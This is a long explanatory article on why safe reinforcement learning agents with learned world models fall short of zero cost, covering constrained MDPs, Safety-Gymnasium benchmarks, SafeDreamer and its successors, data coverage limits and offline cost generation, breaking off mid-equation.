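# Why safe reinforcement learning with learned world models does not reach zero cost: model error, limited data and the limits of pessimism

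## What does zero cost mean, and how does an agent with a world model pursue it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent picks actions according to its policy, which training adjusts to maximize total reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which is positive when something unsafe happens and zero otherwise. Ideally, the agent completes its task without incurring any cost. Some agents pursue this ideal with a world model, a learned model that predicts the next state, reward and cost from the current state and an action. The agent can use it to predict the results of a sequence of actions before taking them.

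The simplest robot in OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated environments, has one control for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. In the task called Goal, it has to reach a green circle on a floor dotted with danger zones, and whenever it arrives, a new circle appears somewhere else. Progress towards the circle earns reward. Every step inside a danger zone adds 1 to the cost, and in the harder versions so does touching a fragile object. The layout changes at random with each episode (one run of the task), so memorising a route doesn't help.

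Ray, Achiam and Amodei, who introduced the suite in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, preferred to keep the cost separate from the reward and put a limit on it, rather than subtract it from the reward as a penalty. They argued that nobody can tell beforehand how safe a given penalty will make the robot. The robot learns to cut across the danger zones if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing if it is too large.

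### The constrained problem

The standard formal version is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, state it in the usual form:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le b$$

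Here π is the policy, r and c are the reward and cost at step t, and b is the cost limit. The expectation is an average over all randomness, such as the layout of the floor. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 weighs less than a hundredth as much as the same collision at the start. Lim and Yoo note that many benchmark tasks set the limit on the undiscounted sum over an episode, so one has to check which sum a given limit applies to. A limit of exactly zero allows the same policies either way, because cost is never negative and both sums are zero only if every step has zero cost.

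Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, objected that expected cost treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. For example, a robot that spends 25 steps in a danger zone in every episode has the same average cost, 25, as one that stays out of danger zones for 39 episodes and spends all 1,000 steps of the fortieth inside one.

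That figure of 25 is the usual limit. Safety Gym let users choose their own, but *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used 25 per episode to compare algorithms on Safety Gym's successor, which is now a common benchmark for world-model agents. The newer suite keeps the Goal task and the tasks in which the robot pushes a box or presses buttons. It also adds more robots, as well as tasks that the agent must solve from camera images alone. The agent incurs cost by entering danger zones ("hazards"), touching pillars or fragile vases, or running into moving objects called gremlins.

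A cost limit of 25 is far from zero. An episode usually lasts 1,000 steps, so a robot can spend one step in forty inside a danger zone and still comply. In Ji and colleagues' results for the first constrained level of Goal with the simple two-control robot, an algorithm that ignores cost averaged a cost of about 48 per episode. A constrained algorithm, TRPO-Lagrangian, reduced that to about 23, which meets the benchmark's limit, and kept 72% of the reward.

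### Three things that "zero" can mean

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating safety as a single concept. Zero cost, for example, can mean that the finished policy has zero expected cost, that it incurred no cost in the test episodes, or that the agent incurred no cost at any point during learning.

Suppose a trained robot incurs no cost in 99 layouts out of 100, but in the other one it spends two steps in a danger zone, for a cost of 2. Its expected cost is 0.02, so it fails the first standard. If it is tested on ten random episodes, the chance that all ten have zero cost is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%, so it will very probably pass the second. Ten episodes is a realistic test size, since *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the world-model agent best known for "nearly zero" cost, averaged its evaluations over ten.

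The same robot may have done far worse during training. Ray and colleagues proposed a separate measure for this, the cost rate, which divides all the cost incurred in training by the number of training steps. Over two million steps, a cost rate of 0.01 amounts to 20,000 unsafe steps. These hurt nobody in a simulator, but on a factory floor they would be the harm that the constraint exists to prevent.

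An agent can also finish training without a single violation (here, an episode with any cost) and still not have learned to avoid danger. This may happen to a robot trained only in layouts where the danger zones lie far from any route to the goal. Learning from a fixed set of recorded data is an extreme case. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes it as inherently safe during training, because the agent never acts in the environment. That does not show whether the agent will be safe once it is deployed.

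Guarantees of safety during training are also rarer. Among the methods in Wachi and colleagues' survey that learn by acting under a limit on expected total cost, only DOPE had a proof that covered training. Most methods with such proofs use stricter formulations. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for instance, requires the constraint to hold with probability one at every stage, including during learning.

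In the strict sense, zero cost is the first of the three, an expected total cost of exactly zero, so that no situation the policy can reach incurs any cost. According to an inequality in the survey, the chance that an episode contains any unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. For the robot above, an expected 0.02 unsafe steps caps the chance of a violation at 2% (the true figure is 1%). An expected 25 gives a bound of 2,500%, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 100%. A limit on summed cost and a limit on the probability of harm coincide at zero, but in general they are different requirements, as *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also observes.

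Zero cost has little value unless the robot also does its task. Huang and colleagues point out that the robot starts in a safe spot in the environments they used, so it could keep its cost at zero by never moving. Ji and colleagues' comparison includes a similar result, in which one constrained algorithm scored 0.00 on both cost and reward on the Goal task with a four-legged robot.

### How the agent uses its model

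The robot seldom sees its whole state, since one obstacle may hide another. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a world model in two parts. The first condenses the history of observations and actions into an internal state. The second takes this state and a candidate action and gives a probability distribution over the next internal state, the next observation, the reward and the cost. Repeatedly feeding the predicted internal state back in with another action produces an imagined rollout, a trajectory that exists only in the model.

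One use for imagined rollouts is planning at each step. Huang and colleagues' planner works roughly as follows:

- From the current state it draws many candidate sequences of actions, some at random and some from a policy that has learned to seek reward.
- It runs each sequence through the world model and adds up the predicted reward and cost.
- If enough sequences stay under the cost limit, it ranks those by reward. If too few do, it ranks all of them by lowest cost.
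- It draws new candidates resembling the best ones and repeats the process several times.

The robot then carries out only the first action of the final sequence, observes where it ended up, and plans again. Planning at every step takes computing time, which a fast-moving robot may not have.

The alternative is to train a policy on imagined rollouts. The agent starts from states in its stored experience, runs the policy inside the model for a short stretch (15 steps in Huang and colleagues' version), and adjusts the policy to increase predicted reward and reduce predicted cost. It uses the real environment to collect fresh data for the model. Once trained, the policy can run without the model, although Wang and colleagues caution that it may keep any biases it learned from the imagined rollouts.

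Fifteen steps are very few in an episode of 1,000. A robot that heads at speed towards a pillar twenty steps away looks perfectly safe over the next fifteen. To see further, the agent learns a cost critic, a function that estimates the total future cost from a given state:

$$V_c(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}c_{t+k}\;\Big|\;s_t=s\Big]$$

The agent adds the critic's estimate at the end of the rollout to the costs predicted along the way. Training uses the same kind of sum, moving the critic's estimate for each state towards the current cost plus the discounted estimate for the next state. When the world model generates those next states, its errors also enter the critic's estimates.

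The agent still needs some way to weigh predicted cost against predicted reward, and the usual device is a Lagrange multiplier, written λ. It turns the constrained problem into

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-b\big)$$

One can read λ as a price on cost. Say that a short cut through a danger zone gains the robot 3 units of reward and incurs 2 of cost. At a price of 1 the short cut pays, and at a price of 2 it doesn't. Training moves the price by the rule λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − b)), where η is a small step size. With a limit of 25 and η = 0.01, an average cost of 40 raises the price by 0.15, and an average of 10 lowers it by as much. So nobody has to guess the right penalty in advance, which was Ray and colleagues' complaint about fixed penalties. (With a limit of zero the bracket can never be negative and the price never comes down, one of several ways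 in which zero is a special case.)

### Cost in the model and cost in the world

All of these calculations have something in common that matters more than their differences. The safety requirement concerns the real environment. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is explicit about this: expected cost has to stay below the limit under the true dynamics, which the agent does not know. What a world-model agent can compute is the expected cost under its model. Huang and colleagues write the constraint accordingly, with the learned model in the place where the CMDP has the environment:

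$$J_c^{\text{model}}(\pi)\le b\quad\text{in place of}\quad J_c(\pi)\le b$$

A policy's imagined and real costs agree only as far as the model is accurate in the situations the policy reaches. If the imagined cost is zero, the real cost is whatever cost the model failed to predict. Wang and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a robot approaching an obstacle that it cannot currently see. If the model's internal state no longer represents the obstacle, the model predicts a clear path, and the planner chooses it, satisfying its constraint on predicted cost. By the time the obstacle comes back into view, the robot may be too close to stop.

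The agent learns to predict both motion and cost, so it may be wrong about where the robot will be or whether being there is unsafe. The weight on cost, λ, may also fail to reflect real cost. One version of Huang and colleagues' agent adjusts λ using the cost of real episodes, but the version that trains a policy in imagination uses imagined cost, so a hazard missing from the model has no direct effect on λ. Real collisions eventually correct the model because they enter its training data, but only after they have happened.

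Two other sources of harm are easy to confuse with this one. The first is chance. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the next state is the sum of an unknown function of state and action and a random disturbance. Uncertainty about the function is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of data and would shrink with more. The disturbance remains however much data the agent collects. If a wheel slips at random on one turn in fifty, the model can learn that rate from a long record but can't predict whether the wheel will slip on the next turn, so an agent with a perfect model could still have to accept some risk. The failure specific to learned world models comes from epistemic uncertainty, as when a robot has never driven on a surface but its model still makes confident predictions about it.

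The other is a hazard that the cost function leaves out. The first constrained level of Safety Gym's Goal task includes a fragile vase, and hitting it incurs no cost. A robot could smash the vase in every episode and still have a true cost of zero. Ray and colleagues acknowledged the concern that hand-written costs will omit some unsafe behaviour, and replied that an agent could also learn cost functions from human data. Whether or not that works, the problem there is deciding what to count as harm. An agent with a world model falls short of zero cost in a more basic case, where hitting the vase does carry a cost but the model wrongly predicts that the robot will miss it.

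## How close to zero have world-model agents come?

World-model agents have reached very low costs in simulation despite errors in their models. The best-known example is SafeDreamer, which Huang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. On two racing tasks, it averaged less than one unsafe step per episode and still earned most of the reward that an agent that ignores cost would earn. Papers on several newer systems also report costs near zero, but their tasks, sensors and cost limits differ, so few of the numbers can be compared directly.

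### How SafeDreamer works

SafeDreamer extends DreamerV3, a general-purpose agent that Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in 2023. DreamerV3's world model compresses each camera image into a compact code and keeps a memory of what came before. It predicts the next code from the current code, the memory and the next action. Other parts of the network use the code and the memory to reconstruct the image and predict the reward. DreamerV3 doesn't account for cost, so Huang and colleagues added a cost predictor and a cost critic. Both use only the code and the memory, so a hazard lost in compression can't raise the predicted cost.

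Two versions of SafeDreamer plan at every step, repeatedly drawing sequences of actions, ranking them by predicted reward or cost, and drawing again near the best. Their planner uses the constrained cross-entropy method, which Min Wen and Ufuk Topcu introduced in 2018. For each of the next 15 actions it keeps a bell curve with a mean and a spread. In each of six rounds it draws 500 sequences from the curves (with some kinds of input it adds a few from the reward-seeking policy), and then resets the mean and spread of each curve to match the top-ranked sequences. To decide whether a sequence is safe, the planner scales its predicted cost up to a full episode and checks that the result is below the limit:

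$$\frac{J_c^{H}}{H}\,L<b$$

where $J_c^{H}$ is the predicted cost over the H planned steps and L is the length of an episode. With H = 15, L = 1,000 and a limit of 2, the predicted cost of the whole sequence has to stay below 0.03. One confidently predicted step in a danger zone is enough to fail the check.

Huang and colleagues left the cost critic out of this check to avoid its errors. The check therefore misses any hazard just beyond the last planned step, and they acknowledge that the planner may not reach zero cost as a result. To address this, their second version brings the critic back to rank the safe sequences by reward minus λ times the estimated long-run cost. It sets λ according to how far the cost of real episodes exceeds the limit and how fast that cost is rising.

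The third version trains a policy on imagined rollouts. Let Δ be the amount by which the estimated total cost exceeds the limit. Training then subtracts from the reward a penalty of

$$\lambda\Delta+\frac{\mu}{2}\Delta^2$$

as long as λ + μΔ is not negative. Doubling the excess quadruples the second term. The weight μ never falls during training, so going over the limit gets steadily more expensive.

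### SafeDreamer's results

Huang and colleagues tested the agent from camera images on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Four used the simple two-control robot (Goal at two levels of difficulty, Push and Button), and the fifth was Goal with a two-wheeled car. They trained each agent in five runs of two million steps and averaged evaluations over ten episodes of 1,000 steps. They set the cost limit at 2.0 instead of the usual 25. They avoided zero because a learned cost predictor can give even a safe sequence a tiny positive cost.

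The policy-training version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier world-model agent, with 94.3% less cost. Huang and colleagues computed this large relative reduction from normalised costs pooled over the five tasks, so we cannot tell from it how many unsafe steps remained. If LAMBDA had averaged 20 unsafe steps per episode, for example, a 94.3% cut would leave 1.14. Huang and colleagues also lowered LAMBDA's cost limit from 25 to 2.0 for the comparison, and its other settings may not have suited the tighter limit.

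They give absolute figures for three other simulators:

- In Car-Racing, a two-dimensional game seen from above, every step with a skidding wheel costs 1. SafeDreamer averaged a cost of 0.04 per episode, against 580 for DreamerV3, and gave up less than 2% of DreamerV3's reward.
- In FormulaOne, the agent has to reach a goal on a racetrack without hitting barriers or fences. SafeDreamer averaged 0.43 and DreamerV3 about 56. Here the safer driving took away about a fifth of the reward.
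- In MetaDrive, the agent drives through traffic, and a collision or leaving the road costs 1. SafeDreamer arrived in all ten test drives with an average cost of 2.2. A model-free agent (one that learns without a world model) with a penalty built into its reward arrived 72% of the time, at an average cost of 14.1.

The MetaDrive result is the weakest of these as evidence of safety. Huang and colleagues trained and tested on the same road, changing only the vehicles' positions. The agent did learn to wait when traffic ahead was dense and move on when it thinned out, but it still took two unsafe steps per drive, which would not be close to zero in a real car.

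Cost can't be negative, so even Car-Racing's average of 0.04 means that some episode incurred cost. The policy's expected cost is therefore above zero, though only by about one skidding step in every 25 episodes. These results do support a very low average cost in the situations that the simulator generated.

### Is the model to blame for the remaining cost?

Some of the evidence suggests that the world model is a source of the remaining cost. When Huang and colleagues removed the training term that makes the model reconstruct the camera image, cost did not fall at all on the first constrained level of Goal. On the harder level, a larger code gave a larger reduction in cost. A plausible explanation is that a danger zone covers only a few pixels, and a model that isn't trained to reproduce the image can discard them. Giving unsafe steps more weight when training the cost predictor also seemed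 to help, probably because such steps are rare in the data.

Reconstruction is not always necessary, though. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) introduces SPOWL, an agent whose model predicts future codes, rewards and costs without reconstructing its input. Adding reconstruction reduced reward and did not improve safety. SPOWL receives distance readings instead of camera images, so its input already includes information about where the obstacles are. The two findings are compatible if safety depends on the code keeping safety-relevant information, regardless of whether it is trained by reconstruction.

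Huang and colleagues also blame model error for the results of Safe SLAC, a 2022 agent that combines a learned model of camera images with a Lagrange multiplier. In their tests, its cost fell to a certain level and then stopped falling. They did not test separately whether model error was the cause, and other factors could also have kept the cost up. Safe SLAC uses its model to summarise what the robot has observed, but it neither plans with the model nor trains its policy on imagined rollouts. The tests also used a cost limit of 2.0, while Safe SLAC's designers had used 25.

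Papers seldom report how large such errors are. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) does, for teams of agents that jointly control simulated robots. It compares predicted with actual cost during training and puts the cost predictor's error at about 0.05 over a 14-step imagined rollout. With a limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode, the allowance for those 14 steps is about 0.33, so the error is about a sixth of it. With a limit of 2, the allowance would be about 0.026, and the same error would be nearly twice that. Another agent's error could be smaller, but an error that hardly matters under the usual limit can determine whether an agent meets a limit near zero.

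A baseline in Huang and colleagues' experiments shows that removing model error would not be enough to reach zero cost. They gave a constrained cross-entropy planner the true simulator instead of a learned model, and it still struggled to stay safe in the Button task, where the robot has to press buttons among moving obstacles. The planner looked only 15 steps ahead and had no cost critic to estimate what came afterwards, so it could not account for later dangers, such as a gap between two moving obstacles that is safe to enter but closes 20 steps later.

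The comparison is imperfect because simulation is slow, so the planner could try only 150 sequences per round, against SafeDreamer's 500. Some of the planner's collisions may have come from too little search. Either way, they came from the planning, since the model was exact.

Latyshev and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they tested the constrained cross-entropy planner with a horizon of only three steps, with and without a cost critic. Without the critic, the planner often detected danger too late. They calculate that a threshold of one unsafe step per three-step plan could allow about 70 unsafe steps in a 200-step episode. With the critic, the cost estimates were so high early in training, when the policy really was unsafe, that a strict threshold ruled out most exploration and the agent hardly learned.

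### Results since 2025

*PIGDreamer* (Dongchi Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the closest follow-up to Weidong Huang and colleagues' SafeDreamer, tries to improve the model's information about hidden hazards. It uses the fact that a simulator can provide information that a robot's camera does not show, such as the exact position of every hazard. During training, the agent learns two world models, one from camera images and one from this privileged information. The critics and the reward and cost predictors use the privileged information, while the policy uses only the camera model's representation. Training also pulls that representation towards one computed with the privileged information, so that the policy learns to infer hidden facts from what the camera shows. The deployed robot uses only the camera model and the policy.

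The paper also offers a theoretical reason, that agents without privileged information underestimate future cost, but its proof doesn't seem to establish this. The proof shows that an agent that knows the true state can achieve at least as high a total as one that has to guess. This is correct for reward, which the agent maximizes. But the agent minimizes cost, so its best achievable total is no higher when it knows the state, and the inequality is reversed. The case for PIGDreamer therefore rests on its experiments.

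PIGDreamer's results are fairly comparable with SafeDreamer's. Dongchi Huang and colleagues also used camera images, a cost limit of 2 and ten evaluation episodes of 1,000 steps, and four of their five Safety-Gymnasium tasks were the same as SafeDreamer's. They trained for four million steps instead of two, in three runs instead of five. They also retested the older agents under these conditions. LAMBDA matched PIGDreamer's reward but exceeded the cost limit, and Safe SLAC failed on two tasks and had considerable violations. PIGDreamer did better than SafeDreamer overall, though not in the Button task. Huang and colleagues also adapted two earlier methods of using privileged information to handle cost, and both outperformed SafeDreamer on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

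The claim of nearly zero cost is harder to assess because the paper's figures for PIGDreamer are inconsistent. For the Goal task with the two-wheeled car, the average cost is 0.43 in a comparison of ways to generate imagined rollouts, 0.93 in a comparison with another method of using privileged information, and 4.2 in a comparison with model-free algorithms. The cost in the Button task is 2.01 in one place and 12.5 in another. In the comparison with model-free algorithms, PIGDreamer's average cost over four tasks is 6.0, three times its limit. The paper does not explain the differences. They could come from different training lengths or different runs, but a reader can't tell which figure describes the finished agent.

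That last comparison is also flawed because the model-free algorithms, whose scores Dongchi Huang and colleagues took from an existing benchmark, ran with a cost limit of 25. An average cost of 28 under that limit is little evidence of how an algorithm would do under a limit of 2.

The PIGDreamer paper also reports results on a second benchmark, Guard, which has more complicated robots. With a four-legged robot among eight hazards, PIGDreamer's average cost was 0.92 and SafeDreamer's was 1.00, while PIGDreamer's reward was more than five times as high. With a humanoid robot, both methods had costs above 10, so the near-zero costs on wheeled robots evidently don't carry over to every type of robot. The paper's headline gain of 136% on Guard is in reward; PIGDreamer's average cost was slightly higher than SafeDreamer's, at 4.59 against 4.24.

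SPOWL takes a different approach, in which a cautious policy and a planner compete for control at each step. The agent carries out the planned action only if its critics rate that action at least as good as the policy's on both reward and cost. Latyshev and colleagues trained the policy with a strict cost threshold of 0.1 and compared the agents after five million steps. They gave SafeDreamer the same distance readings as SPOWL instead of camera images. These were the average results per episode:

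| Task | SPOWL: reward | SPOWL: cost | SafeDreamer: reward | SafeDreamer: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, level 1 | 26.9 | 1.5 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| Goal, level 2 | 13.7 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Push | 18.7 | 1.8 | 12.5 | 7.3 |
| Button | 10.0 | 5.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Goal, two-wheeled car | 31.3 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 0 |
| Goal, "Doggo" robot | 19.0 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Goal, "Ant" robot | 38.9 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 |

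TD-MPC2, the agent on which SPOWL builds, ignores cost and averaged costs between 34 and 179 on these tasks. SPOWL removed most of that cost and kept a good part of the reward. Latyshev and colleagues call 4.8 or 5.4 unsafe steps per episode "near-zero", which is a subjective judgement.

Some of SafeDreamer's zero costs are more meaningful than others. With the Ant robot, SafeDreamer never really started, because its software needs episodes longer than 16 steps and this task can end sooner. With Doggo, it earned almost no reward. It earned some reward on the second level of Goal and with the car, so those two zeros are more meaningful, though the rewards are far below SPOWL's. Wang and colleagues warn that an apparent gain in safety may come from an easier benchmark or frequent stops rather than a better grasp of risk. Average cost alone cannot distinguish these cases. *SafeDojo* (2026),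 which improves robot-control models inside a learned video simulator, reports a combined measure, the rate of "safe success", alongside the plain success rate.

The retest also shows how sensitive such results are to the setup. Weidong Huang's team had reported nearly zero cost on the first level of Goal, including in a version with sensor readings, which they adapted to make the model easier to learn. Latyshev and colleagues measured an average cost of 10.3, with a spread of 9.5 between runs, so some runs were probably safe and others weren't. Since SafeDreamer competes with their own system, they may not have tuned it as carefully as its designers would have. But anyone deploying SafeDreamer would face the same uncertainty about whether their run was safe.

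The most recent claim of nearly zero cost has the weakest support. *Nightmare Dreamer* (Oseni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains two policies inside a world model. One is trained to maximize reward, and the other to reduce cost while imitating the first as closely as possible. A separate network is trained to tell their actions apart. At every step, the agent uses the world model to predict the total cost of continuing with the reward-maximizing policy. If that total exceeds a safety budget, the cost-reducing policy chooses the action instead.

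Oseni and colleagues tested Nightmare Dreamer from camera images on one task, Circle, with the simple robot and the two-wheeled car. The robot earns reward by moving in a circle and incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a boundary. Circle is simpler than Goal or Button, where hazards are scattered around or move. Nightmare Dreamer kept its cost below the budget and close to zero after one million steps, while the model-free baselines had ten million. However, the paper shows costs only as curves and doesn't give the budget as a number. Oseni and colleagues claim nearly zero violations in the abstract and zero in the conclusion, but the curves support at most the claim of nearly zero. They leave a comparison with other world-model agents to future work, so we can't rank Nightmare Dreamer against SafeDreamer or SPOWL.

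### The cost of learning

The averages above all describe finished agents. Agents can do much more harm during training, and Latyshev and colleagues' figures allow an estimate. On the first level of Goal, SafeDreamer's cost rate over the whole of training was 0.016 per step, or a total of about 80,000 over five million steps. SPOWL's rate was 0.0133, for a total of about 66,500. SPOWL's average cost was therefore about 13 per 1,000 steps during training, compared with 1.5 per episode at the end. Latyshev and colleagues name violations early in training as a limitation of their method. Both agents' totals are still far below TD-MPC2's, which is more than 250,000, so learning with a cost signal did make training safer.

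Agents that train only inside a learned simulator or on recorded data incur no real cost while they learn, even if the simulator is badly wrong. This applies to four of the methods in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026). A conventional agent in the same paper learned in the real environment and spent about 50,000 steps on the grass, which counts as unsafe in that task.

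An agent can also learn in the real environment and stay within a cost limit throughout. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) reports this for an agent called SOOPER, including on a real race car. SOOPER started with a cautious policy trained on recorded data and improved on it. Unless the limit is zero, though, an agent can stay within it and still incur some cost.

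## Why can a learned world model not cover every situation?

There are too many possible situations for any record to contain them all. If the floor in Safety Gym's Goal task were a grid of 20 by 20 squares, ten identical obstacles could be placed on it in about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ ways. SafeDreamer's two million training steps make 2,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, with one layout each. Even if every layout were different, the agent would see only about one in 10¹⁶ of the possible layouts, and this count ignores the robot's position, heading and speed.

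The model therefore has to generalise, and often it can, because most of a layout doesn't matter at any given moment. What happens to a robot beside a vase depends on the vase and the robot's speed and steering, and hardly at all on an obstacle at the far end of the floor. A model that has learned what happens near one vase can therefore handle a vast number of layouts that weren't in its data. It is much less reliable when the situation isn't made of familiar parts, for example when two moving obstacles close in from both sides and the data only contain one at a time.

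### Measuring coverage

Coverage is the extent to which the training data contain the states and actions that a policy will meet. One can measure it by comparing two frequencies. Let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its steps in which policy π is in state s and takes action a, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of the data that this pair makes up. The coverage ratio is the worst mismatch between them:

$$C(\pi)=\max_{s,a}\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

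If a policy spends 2% of its steps squeezing between two pillars and such steps make up 0.1% of the data, the ratio C is at least 20. The model's average error along the policy's path is at most C times its average error on the data. With a ratio of 20, a model that mispredicts one in 1,000 recorded steps could mispredict up to one in 50 of the policy's steps.

For a pair that the policy visits and the data lack, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. The bound then gives no information, however accurate the model is on its training data. (In a continuous environment no exact state ever recurs, so one has to compare small regions instead of single points. How small they should be depends on how far one trusts the model to generalise.)

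### Two worlds with the same data

The infinite ratio reflects a real limit that no better method could avoid. For example, a floor might have a metal grate that the robot has never driven over. In one possible world the grate is sturdy, and in another it is rotten and gives way, at a cost of 1. The two worlds are otherwise identical, so they produce the same data with the same probability as long as the robot stays off the grate.

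Any method that turns data into a policy must, given the same data, cross the grate with the same probability p in both worlds. In the rotten world its expected cost is p, so it can guarantee zero cost only if p = 0, which means never crossing. If the goal lies on the other side, the robot then fails its task in the sturdy world too. A larger network doesn't help, and neither does more data from the rest of the floor. The robot could test the grate by driving onto it, but in the rotten world that would cause the accident.

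The data can't confirm that a grate nobody has tested resembles the others. Most grates hold, so assuming that this one does may be a sensible bet, but it relies on that resemblance. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (Bateman, Yin and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that evaluating a policy inside a world model requires data that show the consequences of the actions the policy will take, unless something built into the model allows it to extrapolate.

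Predicting the outcome of untried situations therefore requires an added assumption, commonly that the dynamics are smooth, meaning that a small change in state or action changes the outcome only a little. Suppose a robot stops within 20 cm from a speed of 0.5 metres per second, and the stopping distance grows by at most 1 cm for each extra 0.01 metres per second. Then it stops within 25 cm from 0.55 metres per second, even if nobody has tried that speed. But smoothness tends to fail where it matters most for safety. Moving the robot's starting point by a centimetre can decide whether a wheel clips a vase, and the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a danger zone.

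Another option is to assume a region where the robot is known to be safe. The robot can stay inside this region or extend it step by step, as safe-set methods do, but extending it also requires an assumption such as smoothness.

A person can also describe the hazard. A robot that has been told to keep off grates doesn't need an example of one collapsing. But a description only identifies which states are unsafe, so the robot still has to predict which actions lead to them. For example, a robot told to stay 30 cm away from vases has to predict how far it will slide on a wet floor.

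### Why the missing situations are so often the dangerous ones

In practice, hazards are among the things most likely to be missing from the data. If the gaps were random, few of them would involve a hazard.

One reason is that a safer policy gathers fewer examples of danger. An agent that averages 25 unsafe steps per episode, the usual benchmark limit, collects 50,000 of them in 2,000 episodes. At SafeDreamer's Car-Racing average of 0.04 per episode, it would collect 80. An agent that stores all its experience keeps the accidents from early in training, but those happened under an unskilled policy and may not show what happens when a skilled one takes a corner at full speed.

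This problem is worse with recordings of experts. If every driver in the data brakes before a wall, a model that predicts "the car stops" whatever the driver does would fit the data perfectly, but it would also predict a safe stop for a driver who accelerates. Bateman and colleagues found that video world models trained on successful demonstrations tended to ignore the commanded action and show something close to success.

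Increasing a world model's size isn't enough to make it cover every situation. This has been proved using a score that measures how much knowing the action improves the model's prediction of the next state. The score can't exceed the information that actions carry about next states in the data. If the data come from an expert who always takes the same action in a given state, that information is zero there.

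Demonstrations also tend to end just before an accident, because whoever is collecting the data usually steps in when a robot is about to hit something. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* that the recording then ends in a state that is still safe, but that would have led to a violation without the intervention. When no sequence of actions could avoid the violation, the state is infeasible. For example, a robot moving at 1 metre per second that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 cm to stop. If it is 20 cm from a wide wall and can't swerve in time, it will hit the wall. The recording gives this state a cost of zero, the same as a robot standing in the middle of an empty room, so an algorithm that relies on recorded costs treats the two as equally safe.

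Finally, the model can omit a hazard when it compresses the camera image, and training it to reconstruct the image, as SafeDreamer does, may not prevent this. In a frame of 224 by 224 pixels, a vase 10 pixels wide and 10 high covers 0.2% of the image. If training minimises the average error over all pixels, leaving the vase out barely increases that error. Training the model to predict reward doesn't necessarily make it retain the vase either. As Wang and colleagues note, two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something that determines which action is safe. For example, the expected reward may be the same whether a vase is to the left or right of the path, but the robot should swerve right in the first case and left in the second.

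Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, found that when a model compresses and reconstructs a maze it hasn't seen before, it may put the robot and the goal in the right places but reproduce the walls of a different maze from the training data. Every imagined rollout then starts from the wrong walls. Their world model had learned from 200 simulated tasks. Its reconstruction quality was 38 decibels on those tasks and 17 on ten new ones, which means the squared error was more than a hundred times larger on the new tasks. Fine-tuning on recordings of the new tasks brought the quality back to 38 decibels, which supports their view that the cause was the coverage of the training data rather than the design of the network.

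### Learning about hazards without examples

Xue and colleagues' method, PROCO, is designed to learn safe behaviour from data with hardly any hazards in it. It combines a learned model of the dynamics with a plain-language description of the hazard. The setting is offline, so the agent has only recorded data and can't try out actions. The recordings contain no violations, apart from up to 100 unsafe transitions (single steps with an unsafe state) that the method may use to check its results.

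First, Xue and colleagues prompt a large language model to turn the description into a cost function that is a little more cautious than the description. The cost function is a short program that takes the robot's sensor readings and returns 1 for unsafe or 0 for safe. They then check that the program flags all 100 unsafe examples and between 10% and 30% of the safe recordings. If it doesn't, they give the language model the numbers and ask for a new version, up to ten times. In one task, the description made anything within 30 cm of a danger zone unsafe. The first program used exactly that distance for danger zones and flagged 2% of the safe data. The next flagged 40%, which was too much, and the last used 45 cm.

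PROCO then trains seven models of the dynamics on the safe recordings and keeps the five most accurate. Starting from recorded states, it simulates what the policy would do next, with random noise added to the actions, and keeps only the rollouts that contain a violation according to the new cost function. These rollouts give the agent simulated violations to learn from, which its recorded data lack.

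The remaining step is to work out which recorded states are infeasible. Let $h(s)$ be positive if state s is unsafe, and zero or negative otherwise. PROCO learns a value $Q_h(s,a)$ for each action by repeating the update

$$Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\Big\{h(s),\;\max_{s'\in\hat T(s,a)}\min_{a'}Q_h(s',a')\Big\}$$

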